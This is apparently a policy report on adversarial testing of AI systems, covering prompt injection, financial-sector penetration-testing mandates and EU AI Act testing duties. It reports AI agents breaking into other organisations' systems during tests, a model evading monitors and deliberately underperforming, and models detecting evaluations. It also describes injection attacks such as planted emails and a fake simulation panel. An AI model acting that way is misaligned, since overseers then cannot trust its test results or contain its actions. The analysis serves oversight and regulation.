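A test result applies to the version that the testers attacked. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same 2,679 attacks, each of which had worked on at least one model, against two generations of Google's model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, so relying on the old result would have meant overestimating the new model's vulnerability.

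An update can also leave a model's security unchanged or make it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on Anthropic's test, with 20.0% against 20.8%. Anthropic reports that in tests of attacks on coding and computer use, its Mythos 5 was more robust than one of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but less robust than the other. A company that switches to a newer model can't assume that the old model's security results still apply.

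Changing the software around the model can have the same effect. OpenAI measured how often agents did harm, such as making an unauthorised purchase or leaking data, in a test of realistic office tasks. Sol did so in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave the same model a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Somebody who later shortened that policy to save money could undo most of the improvement.

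New tools matter for a similar reason. In the competition, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.9% of attempts when it worked through text-based tools and in 16.2% when it operated a computer through its screen. If the email assistant's owner let it browse the web, the old test would not cover the web pages it reads or the new actions it can take. New data can have the same effect. An assistant that starts reading customer reviews is open to attack from anyone who can write a review.

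A test result can become outdated even if the system's owner changes nothing, because attackers find new methods. Gray Swan's data show sudden rises in successful attacks on some models, and Dziemian and colleagues link several of these rises to the discovery of a template that participants could reuse. A system that passed a test shortly before such a discovery might have failed the same test a day later.

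Attacks also carry over from one model to another. The test set included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and they succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten other models worked much less often on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, did. With only 44 attacks the percentages are rough, and participants may have adapted attacks from one model to use on another, which would make the carry-over look larger. But the same pattern appeared in the earlier competition, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. A successful attack on a strong model is therefore a good reason to re-test weaker ones, even if nobody has attacked them yet.

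Repaired flaws can return because retraining changes a model's behaviour in many places at once, though measurements of this are harder to find. OpenAI checks for it with regression tests, which try jailbreaks from previous rounds on the new model. But when Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same, unrepaired models, many failed, although about half or more worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A single failed retry is therefore weak evidence of a repair.

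Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's newer benchmark replaced the one from the 2025 competition for the same reason. Most models had failed the earlier benchmark within ten attempts in mid-2025, but by July 2026 it could hardly distinguish one Claude model from another. A rule that names a particular test could soon require one that every system passes.

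A test result has no fixed lifetime. A result for a stable system with few permissions might stay useful for a year, while one for an agent that gets a new model every month could be out of date before the testers finish their report. A change to the model, tools, data or instructions is a better trigger for re-testing than an expiry date, but an expiry date is still a sensible backup because the system's owner may not hear about a new attack method.

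### Models that recognise a test

People who rely on a test result normally assume that the system behaves the same way in real use as it did in the test. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, for instance because the inbox it has been given contains only six emails and one of them is suspicious. If it then behaves more cautiously, the test will make it look safer than it is.

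OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of its results for Astra. It also looks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, not just about the task. In the more serious form, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI can measure metagaming only when it appears in the model's written reasoning, and Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

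Astra was following instructions when it evaded the monitors, so this is evidence only that it can evade them. OpenAI found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But Astra's ability weakens any argument that a model must be behaving naturally because its reasoning looks innocent.

A model that suspects a test may refuse an injected instruction that it would follow in a real inbox, or it may be less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake. The most widely successful template in the second Gray Swan competition used the claim that the agents were in a simulation. Dziemian and colleagues think it worked because the models took the fake control panel for a source of authority, though a belief that the consequences weren't real may also have helped.

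Testers can reduce the problem by using real tasks, which probably look less like a test than invented scenarios. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to estimate how Astra would behave, and Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, so part of the difference could be because Astra revealed less in its reasoning.

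In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding system. It built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face while working on similar problems. Sol pursued the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use, because the test covers only two planted services in an unusual setting.

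Testers can compare the email assistant's test results with how it later behaves at work. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test.

### Does testing reduce later harm?

Developers use the flaws that testing finds to make their models harder to attack. The drops from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models and from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models are good evidence that the second model in each pair resists these attacks better. OpenAI credits much of its improvement to training against an automated attacker, which it probably could not have done without adversarial testing.

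A lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily reduce harm. If the rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% but attackers targeted 2.75 times as many agents, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. Owners may also respond to better test results by giving their agents more permissions, so that each successful attack does more damage. And attackers who can no longer inject instructions may steal a password instead.

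Individual cases suggest, but do not prove, that adversarial testing prevents attacks. Outside researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it, knowing of no case in which it had been used against customers. The researchers may have prevented a serious theft, but nobody can know whether criminals would have found the flaw, or whether some had already used it unnoticed. Srivastava and colleagues write that research shows red teaming makes organisations significantly better at anticipating and reducing risks. That is plausible, but organisations that anticipate risks better do not necessarily have fewer incidents.

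Evidence is missing on whether organisations that test their AI systems have fewer later incidents than similar ones that don't. A simple survey could mislead in either direction. Companies that pay for testing probably also limit permissions and train their staff, which would make testing look more effective than it is. But they may also be better at noticing attacks and so report more incidents, which could make testing appear to cause them.

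A randomised study would avoid the first of these problems but would have to be large. If 1% of companies suffered a serious attack on an AI system each year and testing halved that, researchers would need about 4,700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A government that introduced a testing requirement in stages could get some of the same information more cheaply by randomly choosing which companies start first and requiring both groups to keep the same logs and report incidents in the same way. It would also need to record what each company did with its test results, because a company that fixed none of the problems found would still count as tested.

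Majumdar and colleagues point out that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem, and they recommend also monitoring AI systems while they are in use. Monitoring would also supply the incident records needed to study testing.

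## What has compulsory attack testing achieved in finance and government IT?

Banks, companies that handle card payments and firms that sell cloud services to the US government already have to let testers attack their ordinary computer systems. Their experience is the closest evidence of what a testing mandate for AI would do. It shows that a mandate can get tests done and repairs planned. It is much weaker evidence on whether a mandate prevents break-ins, because supervisors publish what the testers found but very little about what happened afterwards.

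### Four designs

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, comes from a council set up by the large card companies. The standard binds shops and their suppliers through contracts. Of the four designs, it has the most routine penetration tests.

The Bank of England's CBEST is more ambitious. Its testers work on live systems and imitate the attackers a particular institution is likely to face. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators have used CBEST since 2014 and agree which firms to ask. They can also ask for a test after an incident, and a firm can volunteer. The regulators formally only request a test, but a bank can hardly refuse its own supervisor.

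TIBER-EU is the European framework for the same kind of test. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER EU* (2024) says it focuses heavily on what the tested institution can learn. TIBER-EU is guidance, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made threat-led penetration tests compulsory for large financial institutions. The European Central Bank (ECB) revised the framework to match, as it announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). The ECB also oversees the tests of the euro area's most significant banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

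FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Under control CA-8(2) in Revision 5 of its requirements, providers run red-team exercises in addition to ordinary penetration tests.

| | Payment-card standard | CBEST | DORA | FedRAMP CA-8(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Companies that handle card data, except many small shops | Important financial firms that the regulators choose | Systemically important banks, clearing houses and other large institutions | Cloud services at the moderate and high security levels |
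| How often | Yearly and after significant changes | When the regulators ask | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | The control sets no interval, but the ordinary penetration test is yearly |
| Who may test | Qualified employees or outsiders, independent of those who run the systems | Outside firms with Bank of England accreditation | Experienced outsiders, or the institution's own testers if the authority agrees | The control doesn't require outsiders |
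| Who sees the results | The company and its assessor | The firm and its regulators | The institution and the authority | The provider, its assessor and the agencies that use the service |
| What follows a failure | Repairs and a repeat test | A repair plan that the regulator tracks | A repair plan that goes to the authority | An entry on a repair list with deadlines, and possibly loss of approval |

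DORA's three-year interval is in Article 26, which Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which institutions must test. A payment company, for example, has to test if it handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt an institution whose importance or risks don't justify a test, and can require tests from others whose importance or risks do. The Commission limits the duty because the tests are complex and can disrupt live systems. Institutions must also run smaller tests on critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes or incidents, as the Austrian regulator FMA explains in *DORA*.

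An institution that completes a DORA test gets an attestation from the authority confirming that the test followed the rules. The attestation doesn't certify that the institution is secure, and a bank could receive one even if the attackers reached every target.

### From intelligence report to repair plan

Suppose a regulator asks a bank to test the service that sends its customers' payments. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives the bank 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The bank then appoints a control group, a few senior people who run the test under a code name and keep it secret from everyone else at the bank. The regulator chooses the services to test, and the control group proposes the systems behind them. Together they agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as alter a payment.

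The bank hires one accredited provider to gather intelligence and another to attack. For about ten weeks, the first provider studies the bank as a criminal would. It might find an exposed server, or a job advertisement that reveals which payment software the bank uses. It also identifies plausible attackers and writes scenarios based on real cases. In one, a gang might steal an employee's password and work its way to the payment system. If the provider finds a serious vulnerability, the bank can fix it immediately, and the testers can later simulate the attack as if it were still there.

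The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and present it to the regulator in a three-hour workshop. They then have about 14 weeks to finish planning, attack the live systems and review the results. Their targets, called flags, might include the ability to release a payment. They usually report progress every week, and the control group can stop them if they are about to disrupt the service.

Real attackers can spend months preparing, but testers can't. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can test the defences further in. This is sensible, but if the testers then release a payment, the bank has learned what an attacker could do with a login, and not how hard it is to get one.

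The draft report is generally due within two weeks after the attack ends. The testers interview the bank's defenders to assess how well they detected and responded to the attack. At a review meeting, the testers tell the bank and the regulator what else they could have achieved with more time. The bank then drafts a repair plan, revises it with the regulator and confirms when it has made each repair. The test has no pass or fail result. It takes nine to twelve months on average, and the regulator may follow the repairs for another six to twelve months or longer.

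A DORA test is similar, but the law fixes more of the details. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and uses at least three scenarios. The defenders and testers must replay it together within ten weeks of its end. The repair plan must include the root cause of each problem, who is responsible for fixing it and the risk of not fixing it. A bank would need about 60 weeks if it took the full six months to define the scope, the typical four weeks for intelligence, the minimum 12 weeks for the attack, ten weeks for the replay and eight for the repair plan. That excludes the time the authority takes to approve each stage.

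### What the testers found

When the Bank of England introduced CBEST, its director Andrew Gracie expected the results to give "a direct readout on a firm's capability to withstand cyber-attacks", Private Banker International reported. The regulators may get such a readout in private, but they publish only an anonymised summary.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The weaknesses they exploited were mostly ordinary ones:

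- systems without the latest security updates, or with careless settings
- weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or open folders
- accounts with more access than they needed
- monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack
- helpdesks that didn't check who was calling

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that firms had left systems unpatched even though public databases listed known flaws. So compulsory testing has found real weaknesses in live systems at institutions with large security budgets.

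It is less clear that the findings have changed much. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) reported that its results "again" showed the importance of basic precautions, and the 2025 results show the same. Banks may be fixing the particular holes listed in their test reports without fixing the causes, a problem the Bank of England warns about. But the regulators may have tested different firms each year, and the summaries don't separate first tests from repeat tests. Large banks also change constantly, so new holes can appear as fast as they close the old ones. There might have been many more holes without the tests.

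The count of 469 tactics can't show what compulsory testing has achieved. The Bank of England first published its analysis of tactics in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The figure also counts steps, so a tester who took a long route to the payment system would add more to it than one who got there in three steps.

One contrast in the 2025 results does support attack testing. The firms' self-assessments of how well they gather and use threat intelligence beat the targets in every area, yet testers found passwords in the same firms' spreadsheets. The self-assessments weren't necessarily wrong, since a firm can be good at threat intelligence and careless with passwords. But a supervisor who relied on them would have had a much more favourable view of the firms' security than the tests gave.

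### Repairs, breaches and costs

Nearly all the public evidence from CBEST covers what the testers tried, what worked and how firms should plan their repairs. The 2025 results don't include the share of repairs completed, the number of later breaches or a comparison with untested firms. The regulators must have some of these data, because they track every repair plan. They also urge firms to change providers between tests, so some firms have had several. An anonymous table comparing the first and second tests at the same firms would be more useful to other governments than another list of common weaknesses, such as weak passwords.

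Breaches would be harder to study because regulators choose the most important institutions for testing, and criminals probably prefer those too. Tested banks could therefore suffer more attacks than untested ones even if the tests work. Researchers might get round this by comparing payment companies just above DORA's €150 billion threshold with those just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. But few companies are near the threshold, and serious breaches are rare, so such a study might find no effect even if the tests help.

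The payment-card standard has required penetration tests for much longer, but their effect is hard to isolate because they are one requirement among many. In the best-known case, the American retailer Target said that assessors had certified its compliance in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its tills. The certification meant only that Target had met the requirements when it was assessed, and one breach can't show how many others the requirements prevented. FedRAMP publishes a list of approved services but not what the red teams found in them, so outsiders can't judge what CA-8(2) achieves.

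Costs are almost as poorly documented. *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a guide to DORA by the company BAUER GROUP, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 per test but cites no source. The company isn't required to run such tests itself. If the range is roughly right, a test every three years costs about €50,000 to €170,000 a year, possibly excluding staff time and repairs.

IBM put the global average cost of a data breach at $4.4 million. By a rough calculation at $1.15 to the euro, a €150,000 test breaks even if it lowers the chance of one such breach over the next three years by about 4 percentage points, and a €500,000 test if it lowers it by about 13. Nobody knows whether the tests reduce the risk that much. The threshold is probably far lower for a clearing house, because a failure there could cost other institutions much more than $4.4 million.

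### What carries over to AI

The procedure carries over to AI testing better than the timetable. AI tests also benefit from realistic scenarios, agreed targets and checks on the repairs. CBEST's lack of a pass mark suits AI too, since many AI weaknesses have no complete fix. CBEST also requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left vulnerable systems out of the scope, warned its defenders or pressed the testers for a more favourable report. That rule suits AI because a developer that pays for its own tests has the same temptations.

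In AI tests, the direct equivalent of a leg-up is pasting a hostile email straight into the assistant's prompt. CBEST testers are supposed to note every leg-up in their report, and AI testers could do the same.

Secrecy is harder to transfer to tests of AI systems. The European Commission wants defenders not to know about a test because people who know are more alert than usual. A control group can't keep a test secret from a language model just by limiting who is told, because the model may detect the test from its surroundings.

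Existing mandates cover some AI systems. If a bank's payment service depended on an AI agent, a CBEST or DORA test could include the agent. But testers who imitate real criminals take the easiest way in, and if they find passwords in a spreadsheet, they may never need to attack the agent. The bank's test report would then contain nothing about its AI. DORA partly addresses this by allowing one of the scenarios to be based on a threat that nobody has yet carried out. A bank could use that scenario to test for prompt injection, but it doesn't have to.

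The biggest difference is that a bank's test covers one bank, while thousands of companies may use the same AI model. If 1,000 of them each tried 300 attacks and all failed, each could conclude with 95% confidence only that such attacks succeed less than about 1% of the time. If all 300,000 attempts were instead made in one test of the shared model and failed, that bound would fall to about 0.001%, assuming the attempts were independent. One test of the model would not be enough, however, because each company gives it different data and permissions. The developer is better placed to test the model, while each company is better placed to test the systems it has connected to the model.

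Financial regulation has begun to address suppliers that many institutions share. Under Article 30 of DORA, a bank's contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical function must oblige the supplier to cooperate in the bank's threat-led test. Several institutions can also pool a test, and at least one scenario must then include the supplier's own systems. A company that provides an AI model as an online service would probably count as such a supplier. Pooling would spare the company hundreds of nearly identical tests, but the pooled tests would still cover only the functions that financial institutions consider critical.

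The testing intervals suit AI systems poorly. A developer could replace the model more than once during a typical CBEST, which takes nine to twelve months, and a three-year DORA cycle could span several generations of models. The payment-card standard's requirement for a new test after any significant change is more useful, although somebody would have to decide whether a new model, a new tool or a reworded instruction is significant.

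Financial rules can also require testers to have qualifications and experience. CBEST's providers must employ people who have passed specific examinations. DORA's outside red teams need a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration and red-team testing, two more testers with at least two years each, and at least five previous assignments between them. ChatGPT is less than four years old, so nobody has five years' experience of attacking the products that followed it. A government that copied DORA's wording into an AI rule could get experienced network testers, many of whom had never attacked a language model.

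## What does the European Union require?

The EU's AI Act requires only the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Companies that build products on those models have looser duties or none. A voluntary code and a European standard provide much of the detail missing from the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to check whether developers comply.

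### Article 55, phrase by phrase

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. The Act puts extra duties on the provider of such a model, usually its developer, if the model carries "systemic risk". Roughly, this means the model is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

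These duties are in Article 55 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) and have applied since 2 August 2025. Paragraph 1(a) requires the provider to evaluate its model, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks.

The word "shall" makes this a duty, and "documenting" means the provider must keep a record but doesn't have to publish it. The Act does not define "adversarial testing". An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example and allows tests by the provider's own staff. Article 55 doesn't specify how often providers must test, how many attacks they must try, or what attack success rate is too high.

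The evaluation must also follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A standardised protocol may not reflect the state of the art, because standardising it can take years, and by then the latest models may pass it as easily as the prompt-injection tests that OpenAI retired.

The words "of the model" and the reference to systemic risks narrow the duty most. Suppose a software company in Lyon built the email assistant from the earlier examples on a model from OpenAI. OpenAI has to test its model for risks such as helping people carry out large cyberattacks. A planted email that makes one company's assistant forward its takeover documents is probably not a systemic risk, even if it does that company serious harm. If the same email worked on thousands of assistants, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the risk wasn't systemic, because the Act's definition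 covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Lyon company isn't the model's provider, so Article 55 doesn't oblige it to test anything.

### High-risk systems

The Lyon company would have duties of its own if it sold a "high-risk" system. The Act lists sensitive uses that normally make a system high-risk, and recruitment is one of them. A tool that scores CVs would therefore usually be high-risk, and a candidate could attack it by hiding a line in his CV, as in the earlier example.

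Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but the hidden line in the CV is an input designed to cause a mistake.

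Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. Article 15 doesn't name any test, and neither article requires a test to include an attacker. The provider of the CV tool could decide, for example, that hidden instructions must change the score of fewer than 1% of CVs. Or it could measure only how well the tool scores honest CVs, which would give it little evidence that the tool meets Article 15. For most of the listed uses the provider also assesses its own compliance, so people outside the company may not notice this gap before the product goes on sale.

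The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Technical standards may settle what counts as a sufficient test before then. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting several for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity, and their slow progress was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. If the cybersecurity standard requires attacks by skilled testers, it could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 15.

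### The Code of Practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) contains much of the missing detail for the most capable models. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Twenty-one companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have signed all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on testing. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't signed. Article 55 also applies to providers that don't sign, but they must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

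Signatories always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. They also look for other risks. Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets out how they evaluate the model for these risks.

Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, testers must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model in each scenario, such as an experienced criminal gang. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use, and reduce the risk that it deliberately does badly in the test. The signatory writes the scenario and therefore decides how skilled the attacker is, which weakens the requirement. The Code is more precise about outsiders who might steal the model. It describes non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals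 who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar description of people who might misuse the model would make different developers' tests easier to compare.

Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, the more a developer relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it has to test it, including under "adversarial pressure". The Code's examples are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which the attacker retrains the model to remove its safeguards. A developer relies on a safeguard if, for example, it argues that its model can't help anyone build a weapon because the model refuses to explain how, rather than because it lacks the knowledge. That argument fails if a jailbreak can defeat the refusal. Appendix 3.3 is the Code's clearest counterpart to the adversarial testing in Article 55, because the Code's other provisions on evaluating the model mention red teaming only as one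 example of a method.

Under Appendix 3.4, suitable testers might have a doctorate, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years' experience. In a new field, equivalent experience counts. These criteria are more realistic for AI than the five years' experience that the EU's financial rules require of a red team's manager. Testers also get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards.

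They must also have enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. A red-team attack on a bank takes 12 weeks or more, but a program can make hundreds of thousands of attempts on a model in four weeks. Experts looking for a new kind of failure may be more rushed.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must not score materially higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. This means a company doesn't have to pay for outside tests of every small version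 of its flagship model. But benchmarks measure ability rather than resistance to attack, and the developer can't know about a weakness if nobody has looked for it.

The other exception applies if the signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable for subjects that few people understand, such as biological weapons. A company could abuse the exception by offering terms that no evaluator would accept, although it must justify using either exception to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

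The Code also specifies how often to test, which Article 55 does not. Signatories make a full assessment before release, and another when they have reason to think that the first no longer holds. New tools, further training, a serious incident or better testing methods could each be a reason. If the developer makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. A company reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, a stronger model is due within a month or the model qualifies as similarly safe. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it has chosen. For these few models, this is close to continuous testing, meaning tests on a schedule and after each change.

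Signatories send their results to the AI Office in a report, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what kind of test was run, but too few to check a success rate. If an attack worked 1% of the time, all five samples would show failed attacks about 95% of the time (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95). The AI Office can ask for more samples. The public gets at most a summary.

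The Code lets each developer define its own levels of risk and justify its decision to go ahead, rather than setting a pass mark. Outsiders can check some of this after release, because signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the model. If the evaluators follow certain rules, signatories can't take legal action against them for their findings and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

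### Red-teaming the developer's own premises

Appendix 4.5 of the Code calls for "frequent red-teaming" of the developer's own networks and buildings, to stop people from stealing or leaking the model's parameters. Testers might try to steal an employee's password or talk their way into a data centre. The legal basis for this red-teaming is Article 55(1)(d), which requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55(1)(a) separately requires adversarial testing of the model itself.

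A developer could therefore truthfully report "frequent red-teaming in line with the Code" even if nobody had ever tried to jailbreak its model. The Code doesn't define "frequent", and signatories can replace this red-teaming with another measure that achieves the same purpose. They don't need these security measures for a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

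### "Shall" and "should" in the ETSI standard

The email assistant fits better within ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), which covers almost every kind of AI system except those that researchers never intend to deploy. It replaced the technical specification TS 104 223 in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In the standard, the "system operator" is the company that deploys a system.

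| Provision | Who | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure a security assessment has tested every model, application and system before release | Developers | Shall |
| Test the system before deploying it | System operators | Shall |
| Run evaluations again on any released model they intend to use | Both | Shall |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Both | Should |
| Share test findings with system operators | Developers | Should |
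| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Developers | Should |

A company could satisfy these provisions by having its own staff test the assistant only before launch. The standard also doesn't require the test to be an attack. Another mandatory provision requires developers and operators to make sure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, and it is hard to see how they could know this without trying some. But a company that wanted to do the minimum could cite a design review as evidence.

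The requirements also differ between switching models and updating one. If the Lyon company moved its assistant to a different released model, it would have to run evaluations on that model. If its supplier improved the existing model under the same name, the company might treat this as an update, for which new tests are only recommended. But an update can change how a model responds to attacks as much as a switch can.

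Like other standards, EN 304 223 is voluntary by default. It cites the AI Act only for information, and following it doesn't create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

### Other EU laws that could require tests

Data-protection law already requires companies that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. That requirement would cover most email assistants. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on software and connected devices, goes further by requiring manufacturers to test their products' security effectively and regularly. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Neither law specifies that someone must play the attacker, but both provide for regular testing, which Article 55 does not.

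The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover software offered purely as an online service, which is how many companies sell AI assistants. A high-risk AI product that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Large financial institutions must also run threat-led penetration tests, which may include AI.

In July 2026 the Commission also presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which isn't a law and so can't oblige companies to test anything. Henna Virkkunen warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can create exploits in minutes or hours, whereas a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. This warning is a reason to patch ordinary software faster rather than to test AI systems against attackers. In the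 European Commission's press release (2026), she favours using the existing legal framework.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026, a year after the article took effect. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises them to work out which of their models qualify for this later deadline.

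The AI Office has the power to evaluate models, so it could have its own experts attack them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedure, in force since 10 August, for getting access to a model and selecting independent experts. Staffing may limit this testing more than the rules do. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. Fortune (2026) reported that another 38 people would join the office.

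The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday, though the office may have sent the requests in batches.

The European Commission sent one set of requests about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The security questions covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Another set went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission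 didn't name the recipients, and that it left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

That question had become urgent because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them about these incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports, the AI Office had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press.

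In the same conversation, Virkkunen said the AI Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts. The text doesn't go that far. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who does it, and the duty to use outsiders comes from the Code, which is voluntary and has two exceptions. The Commission could still judge a non-signatory's internal tests inadequate, which would make outside testing hard to avoid. But that judgement would be about a particular company, and the company could challenge it.

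The requests don't mean that the Commission has found a breach. No published account describes the AI Office penalising a company for poor adversarial testing, so nobody knows yet how much testing the office considers enough.

### Does the Act reach tests before release?

The incidents took place during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers that stage. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) publicized the dispute in October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't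 enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The Act's text strongly supports Scannell. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2 does cover "testing in real world conditions", but this means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned for the agents to attack other companies.

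The Commission's best argument is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. The mention of development would add little if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. Scannell could answer that the paragraph binds only providers of models that count as general-purpose models under the Act, and that an unreleased model doesn't count yet. On that reading, a developer would have to account for the risks of development once it released the model, but would have no such duty for a model it never released.

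Under either reading, a provider must have carried out adversarial testing by the time its model goes on the market, and the AI Office can ask for the records afterwards. The exemption may, however, remove supervision during the tests, when an agent might escape. The Code partly fills this gap, because signatories agree to assess risks during development and to isolate their models. But the AI Office can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so a signatory that ignores the Code mainly loses a convenient way to prove that it complies with the Act.

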